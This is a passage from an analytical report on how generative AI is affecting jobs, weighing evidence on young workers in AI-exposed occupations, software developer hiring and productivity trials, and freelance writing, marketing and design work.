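If companies hired too many people in 2021, they would need fewer in the following years. The boom was strongest in technology, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether the gap remained without it. The gap hardly changed when they excluded computer occupations and was only slightly smaller when they excluded technology firms. These results also make it less likely that a 2022 change in the US tax treatment of research costs was the main cause.

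They also compared the gap with its level before the pandemic. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed. It has since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the earlier gain, which was roughly gone by November 2022. The other 17 took employment in the most exposed occupations well below its pre-pandemic level relative to the least exposed.

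If employment of young workers had only been returning to normal after over-hiring, it should have stopped falling at its old level. Over-hiring could push it lower for a while, because a firm with too many 25-year-olds needs fewer 22-year-olds. But people hired at 22 in 2021 had turned 26 by 2025 and left the 22-to-25 age group, so this explanation should be weakening by now.

### Remote work and outsourcing

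Remote work could hurt juniors because they learn less when their colleagues are at home. It may also encourage outsourcing, since employers may decide that someone abroad can do a remote job for less. Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. But in the payroll data, accounting for it reduced the gap by no more than 3 points.

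Brynjolfsson and colleagues then repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. The two teams' results may differ because of their data. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and a data company's ranking of how senior each job is, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and workers' ages.

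Jobs that people can't do from home are a better test of AI's effect. Bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists mostly work on site but have fairly high AI exposure. Among on-site occupations, young people's employment also grew more slowly in those with higher exposure. Remote work can't explain this, and outsourcing is unlikely to explain all of it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later. If so, controlling for remote work also removes part of AI's effect.

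### Graduates and what they know

A surplus of graduates would not by itself reduce the number of young people in graduate jobs. Employers would fill the same posts and more applicants would miss out, so unemployment would rise and starting pay might fall. A better explanation for a drop in that number is a general fall in demand for graduates, perhaps because disrupted schooling during the pandemic left them less prepared.

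Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap from 18 points to 9. The interpretation depends on what the share of graduates represents.

It could be a confounder, something that is correlated with AI exposure and affects employment independently of AI. Suppose AI has had no effect, but employers have lost confidence in recent graduates and hire fewer of them in every occupation. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so they shrink the most. In that case, we should trust the smaller number.

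But an occupation's share of graduates could also be the channel through which AI affects jobs. If AI replaces the codified knowledge that people learn at university, occupations with many graduates lose the most junior jobs because of AI. Comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates then removes most of the differences that AI caused, and the larger estimate, made without that restriction, is closer to the truth. The regression gives the same result in both cases, so it can't show which estimate is right.

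It is also hard to compare like with like, because few occupations have many graduates and little exposure to AI. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has more than 35% graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat 9 and 18 as the ends of a range, but AI's effect could lie outside it, because both numbers could still include the effects of other causes and have wide margins of error.

Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young people's employment grew in those least exposed to AI and fell in those most exposed, and a similar split appears up to age 30. Problems specific to graduates can't easily explain that. Where more than 70% have a degree, employment fell overall and exposure made less difference. This could mean that AI affected all these occupations, or that something else reduced demand for graduates.

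Frank and colleagues found evidence against the idea that AI has made university knowledge less valuable. They used millions of course syllabuses to measure how much of what graduates had studied overlapped with what language models can do. After ChatGPT's launch, graduates with more overlap found jobs faster, and those who entered highly exposed occupations had higher starting pay. But the pay figures are a data company's estimates, and the analysis leaves out anyone who had not found a job within three years.

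### A general slump in hiring

A general fall in hiring shrinks the youngest group first, even if nobody is dismissed. It could also explain why young people did worse in occupations exposed to AI. These jobs more often require a degree, so people start them later, and the number of workers aged 22 to 25 depends more on that year's hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked at occupations that don't require a degree and at workers aged 18 to 21, where exposed and less exposed jobs are more similar in how much they depend on new hires. They found a similar gap in both groups, although the sample of 18-to-21-year-olds is small. A general fall in hiring probably explains some of the gap between age groups, but it doesn't fully explain the gap between occupations.

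The best test would be a recovery in hiring, because if a slump is holding back young people in exposed occupations, they should catch up when employers start recruiting again. That test may not come soon. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman Sachs expects the "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year. A recession would make AI's effect harder to identify. Companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, according to Goldman research reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, so layoffs that AI made possible could look like ordinary recession layoffs.

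### Comparing employers that use AI with those that don't

Exposure scores don't measure whether a particular employer uses AI. A more direct approach, called difference-in-differences, compares employers that have adopted AI with those that haven't, before and after adoption. If junior jobs fall by 12% at adopters and by 3% elsewhere, the estimated effect is a fall of 9 percentage points. This assumes that junior jobs would have changed by the same percentage in both groups if neither had adopted AI.

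Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, applied this method to LinkedIn profiles and job adverts from about 281,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its work, as 10,433 firms had by March 2025. In the paper's latest version, from May 2026, junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022, then fell by about 9% at adopters relative to the others within six quarters. Senior employment did not fall. Among juniors at adopting firms, highly exposed jobs did about 7% worse than less exposed ones.

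The fall came from reduced hiring. After 2022, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter relative to other firms, which Hosseini and Lichtinger describe as a drop of about 80%. They calculate this by dividing by 5.06, the average number of junior hires across all firms, but adopters are much larger than average. Adopters hired about 30 people per quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so 4 fewer is closer to 25% of their own junior hiring. Using the 80% figure in a forecast would overstate the fall about threefold.

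The main problem is that adopters differ from other firms. They average 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms. About 24% of them are in the information industry, compared with 6% of other firms, and 47% of their juniors have highly exposed jobs, compared with 22%. Adopters might therefore have reacted differently to the shocks of 2022 even if they had never used AI.

Hosseini and Lichtinger tested several versions of this objection. They used unexpected interest rate changes between 2015 and 2021 to check whether adopters are more sensitive to rates. After an unexpected rise, employment at future adopters grew slightly more than elsewhere, and junior employment showed no clear difference. They also compared juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm equally. They again found a fall of about 9% in junior employment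 relative to senior employment.

The decline starts in early 2023, before most adopters had advertised an AI job. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms were cutting back in anticipation, but firms that already planned to shrink may have been more likely to advertise AI jobs. To address this, they also lined firms up by the date of their first AI advert. Junior employment followed the same path as elsewhere for two years before the advert, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was down 8% after two years. This is better evidence, though a firm could start restructuring and look for an AI specialist at the same time.

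Even if AI caused the whole 9% fall in junior jobs at adopters, that would be only about 1% of all junior jobs in the sample. Adopters have 16% of the sample's employment but about 12% of its junior jobs, because they employ a below-average share of juniors. The true figure could be smaller if other firms hired the people that adopters turned away, or larger if many firms use AI without advertising for specialists.

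Humlum and Vestergaard found no such effect in Denmark, where hiring and dismissing people is about as easy as in the US. Early-career employment fell in exposed occupations there too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Headcount, the wage bill, hiring and separations also followed similar paths at both groups of workplaces, even where employers also supplied a chatbot and training. Chatbot use at the workplace is therefore unlikely to have caused the decline.

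The Danish adopters differ from the American ones, which may explain part of the disagreement. Most Danish employers in the exposed occupations had launched some chatbot initiative, while under 4% of the US firms had advertised for an AI specialist. Encouraging staff to use ChatGPT is a much smaller step than hiring someone to rebuild the work around AI. The Danish comparison group also used AI, since about 40% of its workers had tried chatbots without their employer's support, and this makes a difference between the groups harder to detect. The American data run only three months longer than the Danish data, and neither study covers the agents that employers can buy now.

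Both designs can also miss the effects of one firm's AI use on other firms. If a marketing agency uses AI to win clients from a rival, the rival may cut its junior staff even though it doesn't use AI itself. Comparing the two firms would then make AI look good for employment at the agency, even if the industry had lost jobs overall.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't identify the firms in their payroll data, so they compared states. In the states where people use Claude most, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19%, and the decline was smallest where use was lowest. This is consistent with an AI effect, but states with heavy use also tend to have large technology industries.

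### What employers and workers say

A simpler method is to count the layoffs that employers blame on AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. At the current layoff rate of 1% a month, US employers lay off about 1.6 million people a month, so layoffs blamed on AI make up roughly 3 in every 1,000.

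The count includes only announced layoffs where the company named AI as the reason. It leaves out hiring freezes, posts that nobody advertised and teams that shrank as people left. The payroll gap opened mainly because companies hired less, so the count misses the main way AI might be reducing employment. Goldman's model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June 2026, about twice the count.

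Employers also have reasons to misreport the cause of job cuts. Frank and colleagues describe "AI washing", in which managers blame AI for cuts caused by weak results or earlier over-hiring. Adopting new technology sounds better to investors than being short of money. But an employer that fears bad publicity or trouble with its staff may prefer to call cuts caused by AI a reorganisation. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so the count could be too high or too low.

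The monthly figures suggest that announcements of AI job cuts depend on more than what AI can do. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, recorded 38,579 cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, and only 1,265 in October. A change in AI's usefulness can't explain a 97% drop in five months. A few large companies can dominate a month's total, and companies can cite AI less often when it becomes a less popular explanation.

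AI can also lead to layoffs without doing the work of the people laid off. Andy Challenger, of the same firm, argued in April that companies were moving money from jobs to AI even where AI had not replaced the workers. A company that dismisses analysts to pay for data centres could truthfully give AI as the reason, but exposure scores would not predict which jobs it cuts.

Surveys of employers' plans are no more reliable. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite an April 2024 survey of 804 US hiring managers in which 78% expected to lay off recent graduates because of AI. In their own data, juniors at firms that adopted AI became less likely to leave, compared with juniors elsewhere. Reports of what companies are already doing give lower numbers. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a survey in which Goldman's bankers said that 11% of their client companies were cutting staff because of AI, and 31%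 of those in technology, media and communications. In December, Fortune (2025) reported that companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply that year. But this doesn't show whether AI caused the cuts or companies just used it to explain them.

Surveys of workers have a different weakness, because people who lose a job usually know only the reason their employer gave, and people who were never hired can't know why a post didn't exist. A survey that asks workers whether they lost a job to AI can therefore pick up some direct replacements, such as a freelance writer whose client says it now uses a chatbot, but it will miss most of the effect on hiring. Surveys may also record beliefs that come from the news, including those Iscenko and Curto Millet mention, in which most recent graduates believe that AI is reducing the number of entry-level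 jobs in their field.

### A checklist for reading a new study

- What fell, and compared with what? Work out the change from the group's own earlier level, because a percentage of some other group's average can mislead.
- What happened to the comparison group? AI can raise employment there too. Goldman estimates that construction work linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, and builders have low AI exposure.
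- Does the chart start before 2020? A series that begins in 2021 can make the end of a boom look like the start of a decline.
- Could one of the controls be a way in which AI works? If so, look for the results with and without it, and use both.
- How did the researchers decide who uses AI, and did jobs fall before or after adoption? Check how much the two groups differed in size and industry beforehand.
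- If the study found no effect, how large an effect could it have missed? The US household survey, for example, could have missed a moderate one.
- Are the exposure scores fixed? Wang and colleagues found that senior jobs are more exposed than junior ones on average, a difference that one score for a whole occupation hides.
- When do the data end, and what could AI do then? A result from 2024 is mostly about chatbots, even if the paper came out in 2026.
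- Is this the latest version, and who paid for it? Part of the growth in the Stanford estimate came from a new way of measuring the gap.

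## Software development jobs

If AI affects employment anywhere, the effect should appear first in software. Computer and mathematical occupations employ 3.4% of US workers but accounted for more than a third of the conversations in Anthropic's first release of Claude usage data. For that reason, the Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) studied programmers first in *AI and Coder Employment*. But software also went through a hiring boom and an unfavourable change in tax law just before ChatGPT appeared, so heavy AI use alone isn't enough to attribute changes in software jobs to AI.

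### From suggested lines to finished tasks

The first AI coding assistants suggested the next few lines as a developer typed. In January 2023, GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where companies store and review code, launched a version of its Copilot assistant for large organisations. (The office assistant called Copilot is a different product.) GitHub's Copilot could also answer questions about a company's code, but the developer still built the program piece by piece.

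In late February 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Code, a coding agent that can write a code change on its own from a description in ordinary language. A year later, it was writing about 4% of the code changes saved on GitHub, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. A developer in one of METR's studies mentioned tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in 2. Others worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, or ran several agents at once. More of a developer's time therefore goes into specifying the work, reviewing the result and testing it.

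O*NET's task list for software developers is mostly about designing software and meeting clients. Crane and Soto overrode it because it implies little programming, while developers' own accounts of their duties show that they write a lot of code. An exposure score built from that list may miss much of the work that AI agents now do.

### What the coding trials measured

Early trials of GitHub Copilot found large gains. Peng and colleagues (2023) asked 95 programmers to write a small web server from scratch, and those with Copilot took about 56% less time. Cui and colleagues later combined three trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, and found that developers with access completed about 26% more tasks. Neither number is easy to apply to a whole job, because few developers spend their days writing small programs from scratch, and a count of finished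 tasks can rise when people split the same work into smaller pieces.

METR ran a trial from February to June 2025 that was closer to normal work. It recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. They chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, mostly an hour or two long, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to make them much faster.

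METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task times by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, with a margin of error from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with a margin of error from 15% less time to 9% more. Both ranges include zero.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, eight take 9 hours each and two take 2 hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24%. If the developer keeps the two 2-hour tasks out of the trial, the measured saving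 is 10%.

Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. And METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some people for reasons unrelated to AI. METR concludes that the results are likely to understate the gain. A blogger's reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this, with an estimated speedup of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks developers had expected AI to shorten the most, which are the kind they tended to hold back.

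The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* about holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore have been too pessimistic even when it was new, and the follow-up is a good reason not to use that figure in a forecast today.

No trial has measured what late-2026 tools do for developers, so forecasters have to rely on people's own estimates. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by an average of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. But in March 2025, METR's first trial was finding a slowdown. METR's own staff, who knew about that mismatch, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, and a preliminary check of some respondents' public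 work suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

Based on these numbers, I think 18% is a low estimate of the time AI saves experienced developers on coding, and 50%, equivalent to doubling their output, is a high one. If coding takes half of a developer's week, AI saves between 9% and 25% of their total working time. The METR trials provide no evidence about beginners, since the developers in the second one had a median of ten years' experience.

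### Developer employment

An earlier version of the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that by July 2025, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was about 20% below its late-2022 peak. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) also reported a 20% fall in October 2026, but this may be the same figure repeated, so it isn't evidence that the decline has stopped. In June 2026, the latest month of payroll data, early-career employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, which includes developers, was 12% below its November 2022 level. Young developers had already done worse than that by July 2025.

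After ChatGPT's release, average pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than for older developers, though the difference shrank later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the faster growth may partly reflect who was hired. If employers stop recruiting the lowest-paid beginners, average pay rises even if nobody gets a raise.

For developers of all ages, the evidence points to slower growth, not decline. Crane and Soto used the official household survey to follow people in occupations where programming is an important skill. They first worked out how many coders there would be if coders had stayed a constant share of each industry's workforce. If 40 of 100 coders work in an industry that grows by 5% and the other 60 work in industries that don't grow, we would expect 102 coders. If there are only 99, something specific to coders must explain the shortfall of three.

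After this adjustment, coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than before it. After three years, that means about 9% fewer coders than if the earlier trend had continued. The adjustment removes the effect of slumps that hit a whole industry, but not of shocks that hit coders in every industry, such as banks and retailers all hiring too many developers in 2021. Some people may also have kept coding under a different job title.

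### A natural experiment with Copilot

The best evidence that AI itself reduced hiring comes from *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), which covers 5,425 large firms that already paid for GitHub's code-management service. By June 2025, 62% of them had bought Copilot. These firms were already growing faster than the others before they adopted it, so the 1.8% relative rise in their software engineering employment doesn't show that Copilot increased employment.

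Raymond and Dillon got around this by using the date each firm's GitHub contract came up for review. GitHub had set those dates before Copilot went on sale, and its sales staff could offer Copilot at each review. Firms with early reviews therefore tended to get Copilot sooner, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

A year after the review, Copilot adoption was about 19 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, and technical hiring was about 8% lower across all the reviewed firms. If the extra adopters account for the whole drop, their hiring fell by about 36% (in logarithms, −0.087 ÷ 0.193 = −0.45). The margin of error is very wide, from a 3% fall to a 65% fall.

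Hiring fell in jobs that involve a lot of coding. It dropped by about 35% for software engineers and by about 45% for junior software engineers, with a margin of error from 1% to 85%. Hiring showed no detectable change for systems and infrastructure jobs, which involve less coding, or for accountants and financial analysts, who use AI but have no use for Copilot. If the review dates had reflected some general difference between firms, hiring for those jobs should have changed too.

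The researchers detected no change in separations or technical headcount. Cutting hiring by 8% for a full year would reduce headcount by only about 2% at most, because the firms hired about 2.5% of their staff each month, or 30% a year.

The results mostly describe 2023 and 2024, before agents were common, and cover only large firms. People these firms didn't hire may have found jobs elsewhere. Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, though the company doesn't obviously gain from this kind of finding.

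### Adverts have partly recovered

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported in July 2026 that US adverts for software developers had risen almost 15% since Claude Code's launch, while adverts overall had fallen 7%. Developer adverts were still 27.5% below their February 2020 level. They had risen from about 63% of that level to 72.5%, recovering about a quarter of the earlier fall.

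Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in software job adverts between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%, and some jobs are in both groups. Adverts for less senior roles also rose, but by much less. According to Fortune (2026), more than 47% of Indeed's software adverts mentioned AI in April.

The recovery began around the time coding agents arrived, which is some evidence that agents make experienced developers more valuable. But Indeed Hiring Lab doesn't claim that one caused the other, and the recovery may already have ended. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) used data on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide and concluded in November that demand for engineers "has stalled". The data leaves out employers outside the technology industry, such as banks and manufacturers, where many developers work.

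The lack of junior openings probably affects computer science graduates most. The study of graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 wouldn't show this, because it covered graduates of all subjects together.

### The tax rule, over-hiring and AI budgets

Until 2022, a US company could deduct the cost of developing software from its taxable profit in the year it spent the money. A change to section 174 of the tax code, which Congress had passed in 2017, then made companies spread the deduction over several years. A firm that had $1 million in sales and spent it all on US developers would make no profit, but it could deduct only a tenth of the spending in the first year, so it would owe 21% tax on $900,000, or $189,000.

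The burden shrinks with time. If the firm's spending stays level, its total deduction equals 30% of a year's spending in the second year, 50% in the third and the full amount by the sixth. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the US. Job adverts had started to recover before that, so the law can't have started the recovery, though it may have helped.

Some developers probably lost their jobs because of the tax rule, especially at small companies short of cash. But the rule applied to both senior and junior salaries, and equally to firms with early and late contract reviews, so it doesn't explain Raymond and Dillon's results.

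Over-hiring is a stronger explanation for the first part of the slump. At the firms Raymond and Dillon studied, the number of software engineers grew 13.8% on average between 2021 and 2022, compared with 8.4% for all staff. A firm that normally adds 5% a year would have been nearly two years ahead of its usual growth, and could have stopped expanding until 2024. This effect should have mostly worn off by 2026, yet job adverts are still well below their pre-boom level.

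Developers could also lose their jobs if companies move money from payroll to AI, as Andy Challenger described. Suppose a company employs 100 developers at the median salary of $135,980 and starts spending $10,000 a year on AI tools for each of them. The tools cost $1 million, or about seven salaries. If the software budget is fixed, the company has to cut about seven jobs, and the remaining 93 developers must each produce about 8% more to keep output steady. Spending on data centres could reduce payroll in the same way at the largest technology companies. Companies would cut whichever posts are easiest to leave empty, which could hurt juniors, but this doesn't explain why hiring fell for coding jobs and not for infrastructure jobs.

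### More software, and perhaps more developers

TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that AI will lead to more developer jobs because automation lowers prices, improves quality and makes new products possible, so customers buy much more software. The number of developers grew as they became more productive in the past. In the demand model, it grows again if demand elasticity is above the break-even point. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, also reject the idea that coding agents will replace the profession.

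Crane and Soto agree that lower coding costs could raise employment, but think this is more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to develop new products. They also point out that people in other occupations may start using AI for coding tasks. If an accountant can build a reporting tool with an agent, software output grows without another developer being hired. Earlier programming tools mostly made developers faster, and few people outside the profession could use them, so past growth is a weaker guide than TPRI suggests.

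Raymond and Dillon's estimate already includes any extra demand that Copilot created within the adopting firms, and hiring still fell in the first year. That counts against quick growth, but it doesn't rule out growth later or at new companies that sell cheaper software. The evidence so far fits a slowly growing occupation that takes on fewer beginners, and the number of adverts for senior jobs suggests that companies still want people who can direct and check the agents' work.

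The Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects growth, but less than it did before. In July 2026, its *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) projected that software developer jobs would grow by 15.8%, or 267,700. Six weeks later, the bureau's new projections for 2025 to 2035 cut this to 10.2%, or 174,700 jobs, which would raise the total from 1,717,800 to 1,892,600. The bureau now expects about 69,000 fewer developers in 2035 than the roughly 1,962,000 its earlier figures implied for 2034.

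The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* attributes the growth to demand for AI, connected devices, robotics and security software. The bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts 3.5% growth in total US employment, and notes that the bureau usually adjusts for new technology only when there is convincing evidence of a lasting change. The outlook depends heavily on job title. WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook* (2026), which republishes the bureau's data, lists a 7.3% fall for computer programmers, who mainly write code to other people's designs.

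The bureau also expects about 95,300 openings for developers each year, about 82% of them to replace people who leave the occupation. Even if the number of developers stopped growing, replacing everyone who left would still create about 78,000 openings a year. Whether employers fill those posts with beginners matters more to a new graduate than whether the number of developers grows by 10% or 16%.

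## Marketing, writing and design jobs

A company that wants fewer articles from a freelancer can order fewer without dismissing anyone. Freelance marketplaces, the websites where clients post short projects and freelancers bid for them, can therefore show a change in demand within weeks. They also break work into defined tasks, such as a logo or a blog post, that need little inside knowledge of the client. *AI's first substitution*, by the expense-management company Ramp, gives both reasons for looking at freelancers first. Counts of announced layoffs, such as Goldman Sachs's, include none of these losses.

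### Freelance work after ChatGPT

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelance marketplaces, from January 2022 to April 2023. It compared people who offered writing, proofreading and copy-editing with people in occupations that ChatGPT affected less. After ChatGPT's release, the writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%, relative to the comparison group. In a similar comparison, jobs for designers, image editors and artists fell by 2.1% and their earnings by 5.2% after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. The falls are less likely to be a coincidence because they happened in different occupations at different dates.

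The 2% figure probably understates the fall in jobs. Most freelancers start no new job in a given month, so the researchers used a scale that resembles a logarithm but accepts zeros. When there are many zeros, results on that scale can't be read directly as percentages. Two other results are easier to interpret. The chance of getting any new job in a month fell by about a tenth, and writers who did find work took 4.7% fewer jobs. Together these imply a fall of about 14% (0.90 × 0.953 = 0.86). The data also come from profiles that were active in April 2023, so they leave out anyone who had given up and closed their account by then.

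A strong record did not protect freelancers, and the most successful may have lost more. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, a press release from the journal's publisher, quotes Hui as saying that each 1% of extra past earnings brought a further 1.7% fall in monthly income. That can't be right as worded, since a freelancer with twice the past earnings of another would lose more than her whole income. The figure probably applies to a near-tripling of past earnings, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale. Many of the results for top freelancers were not statistically significant. If they did lose more, one reason could be that they kept their prices high while clients got a cheap alternative.

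Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, measured client demand rather than freelancers' earnings. They used nearly 1.4 million job posts from a leading but unnamed marketplace, dated July 2021 to July 2023, and sorted them by the skills that clients listed. The comparison group was data entry, audio and video work. Relative to that group, writing posts fell by 30% in the eight months after ChatGPT's release, and graphic design posts fell by 18% and 3D modelling posts by 16% after the image generators appeared.

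These percentages depend heavily on the comparison group. AI can do some data entry too, and if it reduced demand for that work, the true falls were larger. Graphic design did worse than video editing but better than writing, and its share of all posts in the sample rose from 22% to 24% after the image generators arrived because posts for writing and software fell as well. The study excludes social media marketing and search engine optimisation because demand for them was already on a different path before ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about marketing.

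In the journal version, Hannane, Demirci and Zhu (2025) add that the remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and better paid, and that more freelancers competed for each one. As with young developers' pay, average pay may have risen only because the lowest-paid jobs disappeared.

Demand seems to have fallen first for the simplest work. The University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market* describes a study in which demand fell for proofreading, translation and "About us" pages, and rose for chatbot development and scripts for explainer videos. The decline was steepest for jobs lasting one to three weeks and for those aimed at freelancers with little experience. This can be consistent with heavy losses among top freelancers, because some of them may have built their excellent records on short, simple jobs.

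### What clients buy in 2026

All of these early results come from the first months of tools that are now obsolete. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a newer report by OpenAI and Upwork staff, finds that content-writing posts on Upwork fell more than twice as fast as posts overall in the two years to the first half of 2025. The table gives each category's share of all posts. The 2025 shares and the last column are calculated from the report's figures.

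| Category | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change in share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% |
| Web and mobile design | 5.84% | 5.16% | −12% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Digital marketing | 8.32% | 8.51% | +2% |
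| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |
| Marketing, PR and brand strategy | 1.11% | 1.31% | +18% |

Writing's share of posts was still falling in the fourth year after ChatGPT's release, so the drop in 2023 was not a one-off shock. Graphic design's share hardly changed, although image generators had improved greatly since 2022. However, a category's share can rise while its number of posts falls.

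Content writing makes up 14.5% of the sampled ChatGPT conversations, which suggests that many clients now write for themselves. But ChatGPT use is only loosely related to changes in a category's share of posts. In 43 of 63 categories, heavy use went with a shrinking share or light use with a growing one.

Chin and colleagues also found that projects involving AI had fixed budgets about 52% higher than similar projects without it. On hourly contracts, rates were only about 1.5% higher, but freelancers worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. The comparison includes chatbot building and other technical work, so it doesn't show that a copywriter who learns to use AI will get larger contracts. Both companies also benefit if people believe that AI and freelancers go well together.

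The evidence from clients' spending is bleaker. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses Ramp's payment records for firms that were buying from freelance marketplaces in early 2022. The marketplaces' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms had stopped using the marketplaces by 2025. Among the heaviest users, AI spending rose by only three cents for each dollar cut from freelance spending.

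Some of that fall would have happened anyway. A firm that was hiring freelancers in early 2022 may have stopped because it had finished its website, and the heaviest users were already cutting back before ChatGPT. The records also cover every kind of freelance work. The three-cent figure leaves out staff time. If an article used to cost $200 and an employee who costs $50 an hour now spends two hours producing it with AI, the firm saves at most $100, not $194.

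### Experiments with copy, adverts and designs

In the best-known writing experiment, the economists Noy and Zhang (2023) asked 453 graduates in jobs such as marketing, grant writing and human resources to do short writing tasks from their own line of work, such as a press release. A random half had access to ChatGPT. Noy and Zhang found that access cut the time taken by 40% and raised quality, as graded by evaluators, by 18%. Weaker writers gained the most.

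If drafting takes up 40% of a copywriter's week, cutting drafting time by 40% saves 16% of the week. The real saving could be smaller, because the experiment's tasks were self-contained and didn't involve interviewing a client or getting approval. It could also be larger, because the experiment used a far weaker version of ChatGPT than today's.

Skilled writers can do worse with AI if they use it in the wrong way. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and Chan, who had experts and non-experts write adverts and measured the clicks on social media. Experts' adverts did worse when AI wrote the first draft than when the experts wrote alone, because the experts stuck too closely to the generic draft. Non-experts benefited when they wrote the draft and AI commented on it.

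AI's results look much better when a company can test many versions. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), Lee, Samson and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tested 50 versions of a promotional email on 5.1 million recipients. People wrote ten of them, and AI produced the other 40 by rewriting human versions, with help from a model trained on past tests. The six most successful emails were all AI versions, and recipients opened the best one 45.1% more often than the best human one. The leads in two further campaigns were 46.7% and 36.2%.

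But the AI wrote 40 of the 50 emails, four times as many as people did. Only 22 of the 50 beat the average human email, and at least two of those were written by people, so no more than half of the AI emails were better than the average human one. The gain came from finding the few excellent ones. The model meant to predict the winner couldn't identify them, and its top pick finished 43rd. Companies with only a few thousand customers can't run a test like this, and the test measured opens rather than purchases.

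MediaPost reports that an older study found comparable click rates for AI and human adverts after tight statistical controls, although people clicked on 0.76% of the AI adverts they saw and 0.65% of the human ones. The study covered display adverts on the Taboola network during one month in late 2023, according to MediaCat's *Disguised AI ads outperform human ones*. AI adverts that looked human-made did best, which gives companies a reason to keep someone with good visual judgement.

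*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 50 product designers and 50 product managers. The researchers work for Figma, which makes the tool they tested. Participants had to change a social media app's screens to match a picture, with or without a tool that edits designs from written instructions. Those who had the tool and finished the tasks took about 20% less time. Product managers got most of the gain. Designers had no statistically significant saving overall, and saved time only on the hardest of the three tasks. A tool like this might reduce demand for designers even if it didn't make them faster, because colleagues could make simple changes themselves.

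### Less drafting, more testing and checking

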